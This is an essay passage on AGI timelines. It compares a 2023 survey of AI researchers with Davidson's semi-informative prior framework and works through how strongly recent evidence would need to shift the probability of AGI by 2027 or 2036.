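*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. A straight line between the two points gives 28% by 2036, or a little over 20% after allowing for the years that have already passed.

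That milestone is stricter than Davidson's because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to outperform people, not just match them. Yet the probability the researchers gave it is about four times what his combined rules now give for AGI, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the same survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The researchers answered before most of the recent advances, so their views may have changed a good deal since.

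### Was the prior too low?

One explanation for the gap is that Davidson's inputs were too pessimistic. Using a first-trial probability of 1/100 or more instead of 1/300, or starting the count later, could account for much of the difference from the survey. With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/50 and a start in 2000, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/(49 + 26 + 10), or 12%, and faster growth in research would raise it further.

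The framework can't account for the forecasts of AGI in the next year or two. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, even someone who had been nearly certain of success in the first year would now put the chance of AGI in 2027 at no more than 1/71, or 1.4%. The same assumption gives about 11% with the evolutionary anchor, which starts its count latest. After that many failures, no choice of prior within the framework can make AGI probable next year. Anyone who thinks it is probable is relying on evidence about AI systems rather than a more optimistic prior.

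The other explanation is that such evidence was always supposed to override the prior. Davidson wrote that the more confident you are in arguments about how AI works, the less you should rely on his conclusions. In 2021 he expected those arguments to lower the forecast for the next few years. His correction reflects this expectation. Users of his online tool can rule out AGI before a chosen year, but the tool has no similar setting for those who think AGI is close, so they have to make that adjustment outside the framework.

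Raising the probability for 2027 from 0.8% to 65% requires evidence that is more than 200 times as likely if AGI arrives that year as if it doesn't. Evidence that strong is hard to find, because AI in 2026 would probably look much the same whether AGI were one year away or four. Raising the probability for 2036 from 5.1% to 50% requires a factor of only about 19. A factor of that size seems quite possible, because systems that do part of scientific research are much more likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is a century away. The case for overriding the prior is therefore stronger for the next decade than for the next year.

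Overriding the prior doesn't show that it was right, and even AGI's arrival would reveal little about that. Judged from 1956, AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 under the calendar-year rule and a 29% chance under the combined rules, so arrival by then would be early but not very surprising. It would also do little to settle the argument about inputs, because arrival between 2027 and 2029 would favour a first-trial probability of 1/100 over 1/300 by only about 1.6 to 1.

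The prior still matters to people who find the recent evidence suggestive but not overwhelming. Suppose you think this evidence is 5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A prior of 5% then rises to 21%, and a prior of 10% rises to 36%. If you think the evidence is 200 times as likely, the two priors rise to 91% and 96%, so the choice between them hardly matters.
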